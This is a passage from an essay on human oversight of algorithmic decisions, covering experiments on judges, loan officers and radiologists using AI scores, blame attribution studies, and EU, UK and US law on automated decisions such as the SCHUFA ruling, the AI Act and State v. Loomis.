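Other evidence also fits the idea that judges want to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice has no one to share the blame with if things go wrong, which is a greater risk to the judge near an election.

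Some judges use risk scores to defend decisions they want to make anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges cited the scores selectively to justify punitive measures. This helped them cope with heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and a law that required them both to protect the public and to impose the mildest conditions possible. The judges had plenty of control over the outcome, but the scores made it harder for others to see that they were using it. This is close to what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering.

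A person with the last word may have less influence than the person who writes the recommendation, or more than the official record suggests. In Kentucky, whoever set the cutoff between moderate and high risk affected thousands of decisions that were formally up to judges.

### Are a person and a machine better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

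On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, or about 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, letting a person decide made the results worse than using the AI alone. One of the studies in the analysis used the same procedure for different tasks, with these rates of correct answers:

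| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. That makes the power to override most useful when people are already good at the task, which is also when an organisation has the least reason to buy the algorithm.

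Vaccaro and colleagues compared combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. A combination can improve and still fall further behind an improving AI, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes does not follow. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. With the hotel reviews, AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, which counted as a loss because the AI alone reached 73 per cent.

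Explanations and statements of confidence made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for philosophers who expect explanations to restore control. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis described experiments that gave such feedback.

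Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results by whether people got explanations and feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate comes from only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. Explanations may be of little use until people have seen how often similar ones accompany wrong answers.

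No experiment in the set directly compared people with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Feedback is also much easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a bank, where a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old applications whose outcomes it already knows.

Judgements can be combined without giving anyone the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of several people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Suppose a loan applicant's real risk of default is 10 per cent. Averaging a score of 14 per cent with the officer's own estimate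 of 6 per cent gives exactly the right figure, but averaging does not help if both are 14 per cent. Pooling uses what the officer knows without relying on the officer to judge when the score is wrong, but it makes it harder to say whose decision the result was.

### What people can still add

The experiments in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues are more than three years old, and machines have become much better at prediction since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their lead at 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places. On another test, AI has probably caught up with people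 chosen for their outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, letting a person make the final decision will usually reduce accuracy when the AI system predicts better than that person. Most loan officers and judges are not professional forecasters, so this may already be normal for well-built systems.

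Forecasting contests leave out one important advantage that people can have, which is private information. The facts relevant to an election are available to anyone, whereas only the applicant and the officer may know about a new contract with a supermarket. The judges who beat the algorithm in the bail study seem to have used this sort of information. Even then, the officer's main contribution may be to find out about the contract and record it. Once the contract is in the file, a good model may be better than the officer at estimating how much it reduces the risk.

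And however good the forecasts become, people still have to decide how bad a default is.

### How responsible the overseer feels

Organisations sometimes keep a person in charge so that someone feels responsible, whether or not that person improves the decision. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one action available felt less responsible. They also felt that they had known less about the situation and done less to cause the crash.

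Their only other option was to reject the proposed action. Hardly anyone did, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A bank would give its officers a similar choice if it let them either confirm a refusal or leave the file unprocessed.

The people with a single action also made the most accurate decisions in the rounds before the last. Removing two or four of the six actions brought no measurable improvement, so in this task the AI's help made the drone safer only when it left the supervisor nothing to decide. But the system always kept the correct action available in those rounds. A system that sometimes removed it would have made people less accurate and also given them a good excuse.

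Feeling responsible may not make people intervene. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which drivers said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car. But their sense of being in charge had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Drivers who trusted the car more were less likely to watch the road closely enough to take over. Similarly, a loan officer could sincerely feel responsible for every refusal they sign without reading any of the files.

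### Whom observers blame

Outsiders may judge responsibility differently from the person operating the system. *In the loop, out of sync*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments in which a total of 780 people read about a hospital whose AI system decides how urgently patients need care. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the IT staff who designed it, a nurse and the hospital's board.

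In some versions, the nurse had to approve every classification. In others, she could step in if necessary, and in the rest she had no part once the system was running. Participants held her about equally responsible whether she had to approve classifications or could step in, although lawyers and regulators often treat that difference as important. Participants held her far less responsible when she had no part.

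The second experiment also varied whether the system met the conditions of meaningful human control, described earlier as tracking and tracing. When it did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board modestly more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision vignette*, gave 300 adults a fictional court case in which the final recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating facts. They compared three versions, with average ratings of responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7:

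| | AI organises documents | AI recommends, person can revise | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI system | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Participants may have blamed the reviewer less because the AI did more of the work, or because he had less control over the decision. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since three things changed at once: what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily he could intervene. In the last version, he mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. To find out which explanation is right, one could keep the AI's work the same and vary only how much time the reviewer had to examine the evidence.

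Liu and Li's ratings also average answers about several kinds of responsibility, including blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. For the AI, the average also included its contribution to the outcome. A rating of 4.76 for the AI might therefore partly reflect the view that it caused the mistake, and only partly the view that it deserves blame. Most philosophers would accept the first view but deny the second.

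The two studies seem to disagree. Participants held the nurse equally responsible whether she approved decisions or supervised them, but they held the reviewer less responsible as the AI took over. Participants may mainly care whether the person could have prevented the harm, which would explain both results, though neither study tested this directly. The nurse could have caught the error either by checking each case or by stepping in, but in the last version of his scenario, the reviewer had little chance to notice the neglected facts. The people in the drone experiment also felt less responsible only when they had no real choice. If this explanation is right, ordinary people apply something like the control condition that philosophers set on blame.

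### The radiologist before a jury

Two further experiments asked people to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sues. The proportion of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about AI:

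- 56 per cent when there was no mention of AI;
- 50 per cent when an AI system had missed the bleeding too;
- nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it;
- 33 per cent when the AI had missed it and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong.

The rise to 75 per cent is partly reasonable. If the AI found the bleeding, it was probably visible on the scan, and the radiologist had received a warning. But the weight the warning deserved depends on how often the AI gives false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 98 healthy ones. Only 16 per cent of its warnings are then correct, so a radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan will usually be right. Still, a 16 per cent chance of bleeding is a good reason to look again, because missing it can do terrible damage.

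A 2026 follow-up tested almost exactly that. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers randomly assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before the AI flagged it and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9 per cent after the double reading. The second figure was close to that for a case without AI.

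The jurors seem to have punished a doctor who overruled the AI without visible care. AuntMinnie describes them as punishing doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" the AI, which cannot be right because both radiologists contradicted the AI. The jurors' standard is sensible if the second reading is genuine, but a hospital might also add a hurried second look mainly because it impresses juries.

These verdicts would give radiologists an incentive to follow an AI's alarms, even when their own judgement is better. They would do much less to discourage radiologists from wrongly accepting an AI's all-clear. The radiologist described earlier, who suspected cancer but deferred to a tool that classified the tumour as benign, might well face a more lenient jury than a colleague who ignored a correct alarm.

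### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Yeung later applied to people who oversee algorithms. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in automated systems the person often protects the reputation of the system and its makers by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts emphasised the pilots' errors. Elish pointed out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

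She claims that the operator gets too much blame and that everyone else gets too little. The experiments support the first claim better than the second.

The nurse's case comes closest to a crumple zone. Participants held her just as responsible when nobody could properly understand or control the system as when someone could. But they also held the designers and the board more responsible when the design was bad, so blaming the nurse did not protect them. Participants held her much less responsible when she had no part in the decision, so they were not blaming her merely for being nearby.

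Liu and Li's results go against a strong version of the idea, because the reviewer received less blame as his role shrank. However, participants could divide responsibility only between the reviewer and the AI, so the study cannot show whether the court or the developer escaped blame. The mock trials have a similar limit, since the radiologist was the only defendant. The radiologist also had full power to decide, unlike the people in Elish's cases.

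Lawsuits and internal inquiries often begin with one person's conduct, as these studies do and the hospital experiment does not. If a bank investigates a bad loan refusal by asking what the officer did wrong, it may find a fault and never ask why the officer had four minutes for each file. The way an inquiry is set up could therefore create a crumple zone, even if the people conducting it would readily blame the board when asked.

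### What people assign and what they ought to assign

None of these experiments can establish who deserves blame. If most people held the nurse responsible for something she could not have known, they would be wrong. But people blame her equally whether the system's design is good or bad, and that is not necessarily a mistake. If she could see that the patient was gravely ill, she should have acted regardless of the design, but she had no way to see this if the system was her only source of information. A short story about a hospital may not give enough detail to tell which was the case.

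Every participant also knew that the outcome was bad. Because of outcome bias, the same people might have judged the nurse competent if the patient had recovered. The studies did not include that comparison, so they cannot show how much of the blame was for carelessness and how much was for bad luck.

The hospital study suggests that people may not respect or obey rules about responsibility that they consider unfair. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to find out what people think, but this doesn't justify writing those opinions into law. Many participants also held the AI itself responsible, and a law that did the same would leave victims with no one to sue.

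The mock jurors' judgements changed when they heard how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI is always right, and judge a doctor against that standard. A bank could make the same mistake when a borrower defaults and it reviews the officer's decision to override a 12 per cent score. Its reviewers should know that 88 of every 100 such borrowers repay, and should look at some of the officer's overrides that turned out well.

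## When the law counts a score as a decision

Whether a loan officer really makes a decision is also a legal question. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people have extra rights when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing, so a bank needs to know whether its officers do enough that a decision isn't solely automated. Some legal rules limit what a machine may decide. Others determine who must explain a decision or who is liable for the harm it causes.

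### The SCHUFA case

The leading European ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a refused loan much like the baker's. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong.

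According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. If that was her probability of paying, her probability of not paying was about 14 per cent. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but treated the facts it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

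OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

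- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Article 22 restricts when an organisation may leave a decision to a machine. Under the first and last exceptions, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

If SCHUFA was right about its role, producing a score only prepares for a decision that the bank takes later. Decision theory supports that description, since lenders with different thresholds can accept the same probability and do different things with it. The CJEU nevertheless rejected it for cases like OQ's. It found that her case met all three conditions of Article 22:

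- There was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The CJEU concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
- The processing was solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
- The effect was significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

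The CJEU held that an agency makes an automated decision when its software calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and a third party "draws strongly" on that probability in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

### The gap the ruling closes

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency would not have to give an applicant this information, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank would have to give it but generally would not have it.

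The baker had the same trouble finding anyone fully answerable for the refusal. The CJEU addressed this by placing duties on the company that has the information about the score.

The agency now also needs one of the three exceptions for every score that lenders draw on strongly. If it relies on a national law, that law must require it to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. People must also be able to get human intervention from the agency and challenge the result.

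The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, partly because the relevant German provision regulated the use of scores but did not mention producing them. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA would be breaking the law simply by producing such scores.

The ruling is formally about who decides, but its main practical effect is on who must explain, because the bank still chooses its threshold and grants or refuses the loan. "Decision" here is a legal category that carries certain duties. The ruling does not imply that SCHUFA weighed the harm of a default against the harm of a needless refusal, which is what a lender does when it sets a threshold.

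### Problems with the ruling

Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that a score's legal status now depends on what the buyer does with it. Suppose the agency sends the same score of 10 per cent to a bank that refuses everyone above 8 per cent and to a credit union that weighs it among many other factors. The agency has made a decision about the applicant in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Yet the GDPR requires the agency to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score, since landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores.

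He suggests that the law could treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He mentions the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores. The American rule seems the better model because it extends only the duty to explain. Treating every score as a decision would also extend the ban in Article 22 to scores that lenders barely look at.

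It is also unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. The CJEU relied on how often lenders refused applicants with low scores, but that does not measure the scores' influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If its officers would have refused 93 of them without seeing the scores, the scores may have changed only two outcomes. If the officers would have refused only 40, the scores changed at least 55. The bank could distinguish these cases by having officers assess some applications before seeing the score, but the agency could not.

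The right to human intervention is also less useful at the agency than at the bank. Someone at the agency can delete the stranger's telephone bill and so reduce the baker's risk from 10 to 3 per cent. But nobody there can help an applicant whose 10 per cent is correct and who thinks the bank's cutoff is too strict.

### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU returned to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible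 for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its obligation.

A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

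The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. It held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the agency used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

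Such an explanation would work well for the baker. The agency could write that the risk would have been 3 per cent without an unpaid telephone bill, and the baker would see at once that the bill was someone else's. It works less well for a person who accepts the facts but disputes their relevance. As Baum and colleagues argued with their example of Herbert and the bribe, knowing what would have changed an output does not always show how the system weighed each fact.

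Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that an agency making that claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the agency, then decides how much the applicant may see, which might still not include the weights. National law may not generally deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law had done.

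This ruling assigns only the duty to explain. The agency can also explain only the score, because it does not know why the bank refuses applicants above 8 per cent. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit partly deals with this by letting consumers ask the lender itself to explain an assessment that used automated processing and to review its decision. But the directive protects consumers, so it might not help a baker who was borrowing for the business.

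### Britain drops most of the ban

The UK kept the GDPR on leaving the EU but has since changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

They also replace most of the ban. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank can now generally let software refuse loans without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions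 that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

The British rules therefore now allow most such decisions to be automated, but impose a duty to explain and review them.

The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about these rules from 31 March to 29 May. One part of it, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, sets out what would make a person's involvement meaningful. The person should:

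- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Many loan officers would fail this test. An officer who must refuse everyone above 8 per cent has no discretion, so the refusal is solely automated even though the officer signs the letter. An officer with four minutes for each file may have the authority to depart from the score but no time to consider the data behind it. The requirement for training is hard to meet when the score's maker keeps the weights secret.

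A person also has to be meaningfully involved in every case. If a bank checks 50 of its 1,000 automated refusals, the other 950 are still solely automated. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer complains. That review does not count as meaningful involvement, because it comes after the decision. An employer's decision to warn an employee about lateness does involve a person if a manager reviews the clocking-in data before deciding whether to issue the warning.

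Designing or building the system does not count either, because it happens long before the decision about a particular person. That seems to exclude the board's choice of threshold, though it is the most important value judgement in the bank's lending. The exclusion fits the rule's purpose, because although the board can answer for the threshold, it has never heard of the baker and cannot notice that the telephone bill belongs to someone else.

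The draft says that software does not make a decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A bank would have a weak argument that its software, too, only applies the board's rule to a score the bank has bought, because the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, and the draft lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples of significant effects.

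It is less clear whether the agency that produced the score would be making a decision under British law. In an example from another part of the guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), an insurer gives drivers a risk score based on their social media posts and uses it to set their premiums. The ICO says the score is profiling and basing the premium on it is the automated decision. This places the decision at a later stage than the SCHUFA ruling does. But the insurer both calculates and uses the score, so the example does not settle what happens when one company sells a score to another. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

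Some organisations do not realise that these rules apply to them. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate parts of recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

The guidance was apparently still a draft in late 2026. The ICO's list of planned publications, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version, and the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, describes the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Courts may also read the Act differently from the ICO.

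### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may use solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

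At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not necessary for a loan contract because the bank could have asked an officer to decide. Under the proposed addition, that argument would not defeat the bank's claim that automation is necessary. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result, so the change would affect who may make the first decision more than who must explain it.

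The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the change to Article 22 from its version of the text. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a first compromise in the Council had removed several of the proposed changes to the GDPR. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October.

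The Council's version is not yet law. The Council has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed many changes. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* (2026) of members. On 19 November a coalition of organisations was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stood when the CJEU decided the SCHUFA case.

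### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

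In the loan example, the agency is the provider. The bank is a "deployer", which under Article 26 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules give people the power to intervene, which is only part of the decision, and do not require an officer to approve each refusal. A bank could automate its refusals and still comply if someone monitored the system properly and could step in, although the GDPR might separately prohibit the automation.

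Article 14 is better than only requiring a human in the loop, because it addresses the person's need for information as well as authority. But it cannot ensure that the person overrides the score in the right cases. Most of the judges in the bail study had the authority they needed, yet their overrides made predictions worse. A bank that wanted oversight to work would have to record the outcomes of its officers' overrides.

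Article 86 of the Act also gives people the right to have the deployer explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a person made the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The bank would have to tell the baker about its cutoff as well as the score.

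Without Article 86, good oversight would conflict with the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose a bank trains its officers well, and they grant loans to 40 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. The bank might then no longer draw strongly on the score. If so, an applicant whom an officer refused after a careful review would lose the right to have the agency explain the score, because a person had been more involved in the decision. She could still ask to see her data and have mistakes corrected.

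The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the EU separated the changes to the AI Act from the rest of the Digital Omnibus because it needed to extend deadlines like this one quickly. That law is now in force, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that it postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. So the agency has about another year to comply with Article 14, and the bank has the same time to comply with Article 26.

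### An American court relies on the judge's discretion

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score because a judge remained free to disregard it. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this rating when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

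Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. He could not check its accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the score was based on what groups of similar offenders had done, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It said that Loomis could check the public records and questionnaire answers on which the score was based, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. In response to the objection about groups, it said the sentence was individual because the judge had considered other factors and had the discretion to disagree with the score.

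The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. It also required reports to include warnings for judges that the method is secret, that scores describe groups of offenders, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. Indiana's supreme court had ruled similarly in 2010, allowing judges to use risk scores to supplement their own assessment.

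*Loomis* leaves the decision to the judge and does not require the company to explain its score. The judge can give reasons for the sentence but, like the officer with the baker's score, cannot explain how the software calculated the risk.

Both courts considered how much weight a score carried, but the CJEU relied on a finding about what banks usually did with low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on what the judge was free to do and the reasons he gave. The CJEU's approach is better at detecting decisions that people have in effect left to software. In Kentucky, judges were free to ignore the recommendation not to require money for release, yet its introduction changed their decisions considerably. To learn how much COMPAS mattered in Wisconsin, a court could have compared how often judges gave probation to offenders with high scores with how often they gave it to similar offenders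 before they had the scores.

*Loomis* concerned a criminal sentence and the constitution, while the SCHUFA case concerned a private company and data protection, so the contrast between them should not be extended to European and American law as a whole. In lending, American law protects applicants more than Article 22 does in one respect, because a refused applicant can get reasons from the lender whether software or a person made the decision.

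### Who pays for the harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, unlike the rules described so far, is mainly about compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

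The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult with an opaque system. Courts can therefore order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update or continued learning under the manufacturer's control.

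The directive gives a partial legal answer to Matthias, who thought it unfair to hold manufacturers responsible for what a learning machine does after they have sold it. It makes them pay for harm whether or not they are to blame, but does not settle who should have made the decision.

It also covers only some kinds of harm, chiefly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient might have a claim if a diagnostic tool missed their cancer, but the baker would not, because losing a lease is a purely financial loss.

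The patient would have to show more than a single mistake. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a 0.5 per cent chance of having a malignant tumour. About five should have one if the estimate is accurate. If 30 do, the tool seriously understates the risk, and the patients have much better evidence of a defect. In 2015 the CJEU accepted a similar argument about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. It held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a significantly increased risk of failure, without proof that the particular device was faulty.

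It also matters here who set the threshold. If the manufacturer programmed the tool to report a 3 per cent risk as "benign", a patient could argue that this setting made the product unsafe. If the tool reported 3 per cent and the hospital decided this was too low for a biopsy, the patient's complaint would be against the hospital.

The baker has a better chance under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the agency had attached a stranger's bill to the baker's file. A company that has broken the rules avoids liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. The agency might blame the telephone company, but it would have to show it had taken proper care itself.

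The baker would also have to prove that the mistake caused the refusal. This is easy if the bank refuses everyone above 8 per cent and lends to everyone else, because the correct figure was 3 per cent. But if an officer also considered other factors, the agency could argue that the officer might have refused the loan anyway. So human discretion can make it harder for an applicant to get compensation from the agency.

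Suppose instead that the data were correct, the score was calibrated and the bank lawfully refused an applicant because her 12 per cent risk of default was above its threshold, though she would have repaid. She may have lost as much as the baker, but she has no claim under either law, because the score was not defective and nobody broke a rule.

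## Dividing decision rights between people, organisations and algorithms

A rule that a person must decide about every loan leaves open which part of the decision the person gets. Lending involves at least five decision rights:

- Choosing what the score predicts, such as late payment or complete default. In the loan example, the agency holds this right.
- Setting the threshold above which the bank refuses.
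- Deciding the individual case. The bank can leave this to an officer or to software.
- Overriding the result that the score and threshold would produce.
- Reopening a case when the applicant complains.

These rights require different knowledge. The board knows the bank's reserves and can judge how much a default would hurt the bank, but it knows nothing about the baker. Someone in the complaints department doesn't need to know the reserves and could learn about the stranger's telephone bill in a short conversation. Earlier choices also limit later ones. Even an officer with full power to decide cases works with the agency's definition of default.

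### Formal and real authority

The right to decide does not guarantee effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right "formal authority" and the effective control "real authority". Company executives, for example, have formal authority over their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

In their model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she does so only if she has learned that another option suits her better. Otherwise she approves it, because picking an alternative blindly could be much worse. Approving without checking is therefore reasonable for a superior who knows little, as long as the subordinate's aims are not too far from her own, but it gives the subordinate the real authority.

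A superior loses real authority if she has too many matters to supervise or too little time before each decision. A loan officer with four minutes for each file has both problems. A score has no aims of its own, so real authority passes to the people who chose what it predicts and which data it uses. Their aims may differ from the bank's. For example, an agency that sells scores to hundreds of lenders has a reason to use one definition of default that roughly suits them all.

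Counting overrides is a poor way to measure an officer's real authority. Officers who investigate every file have real authority even if they agree with the score each time, and overriding a few scores a month because a manager expects it may reflect very little authority.

Organisations can also split formal authority. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders leave most decisions to directors but keep the right to elect them and to decide on mergers. A bank's board could similarly keep the right to set the threshold and let software decide the cases.

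### Prediction and judgement

One way to decide which rights to give a machine is to separate prediction from judgement. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction and define judgement as working out payoffs. In their model, a person chooses between a risky action, whose payoff depends on what happens, and a safe action with a fixed payoff. For a lender, granting a loan is the risky action and refusing it is the safe one.

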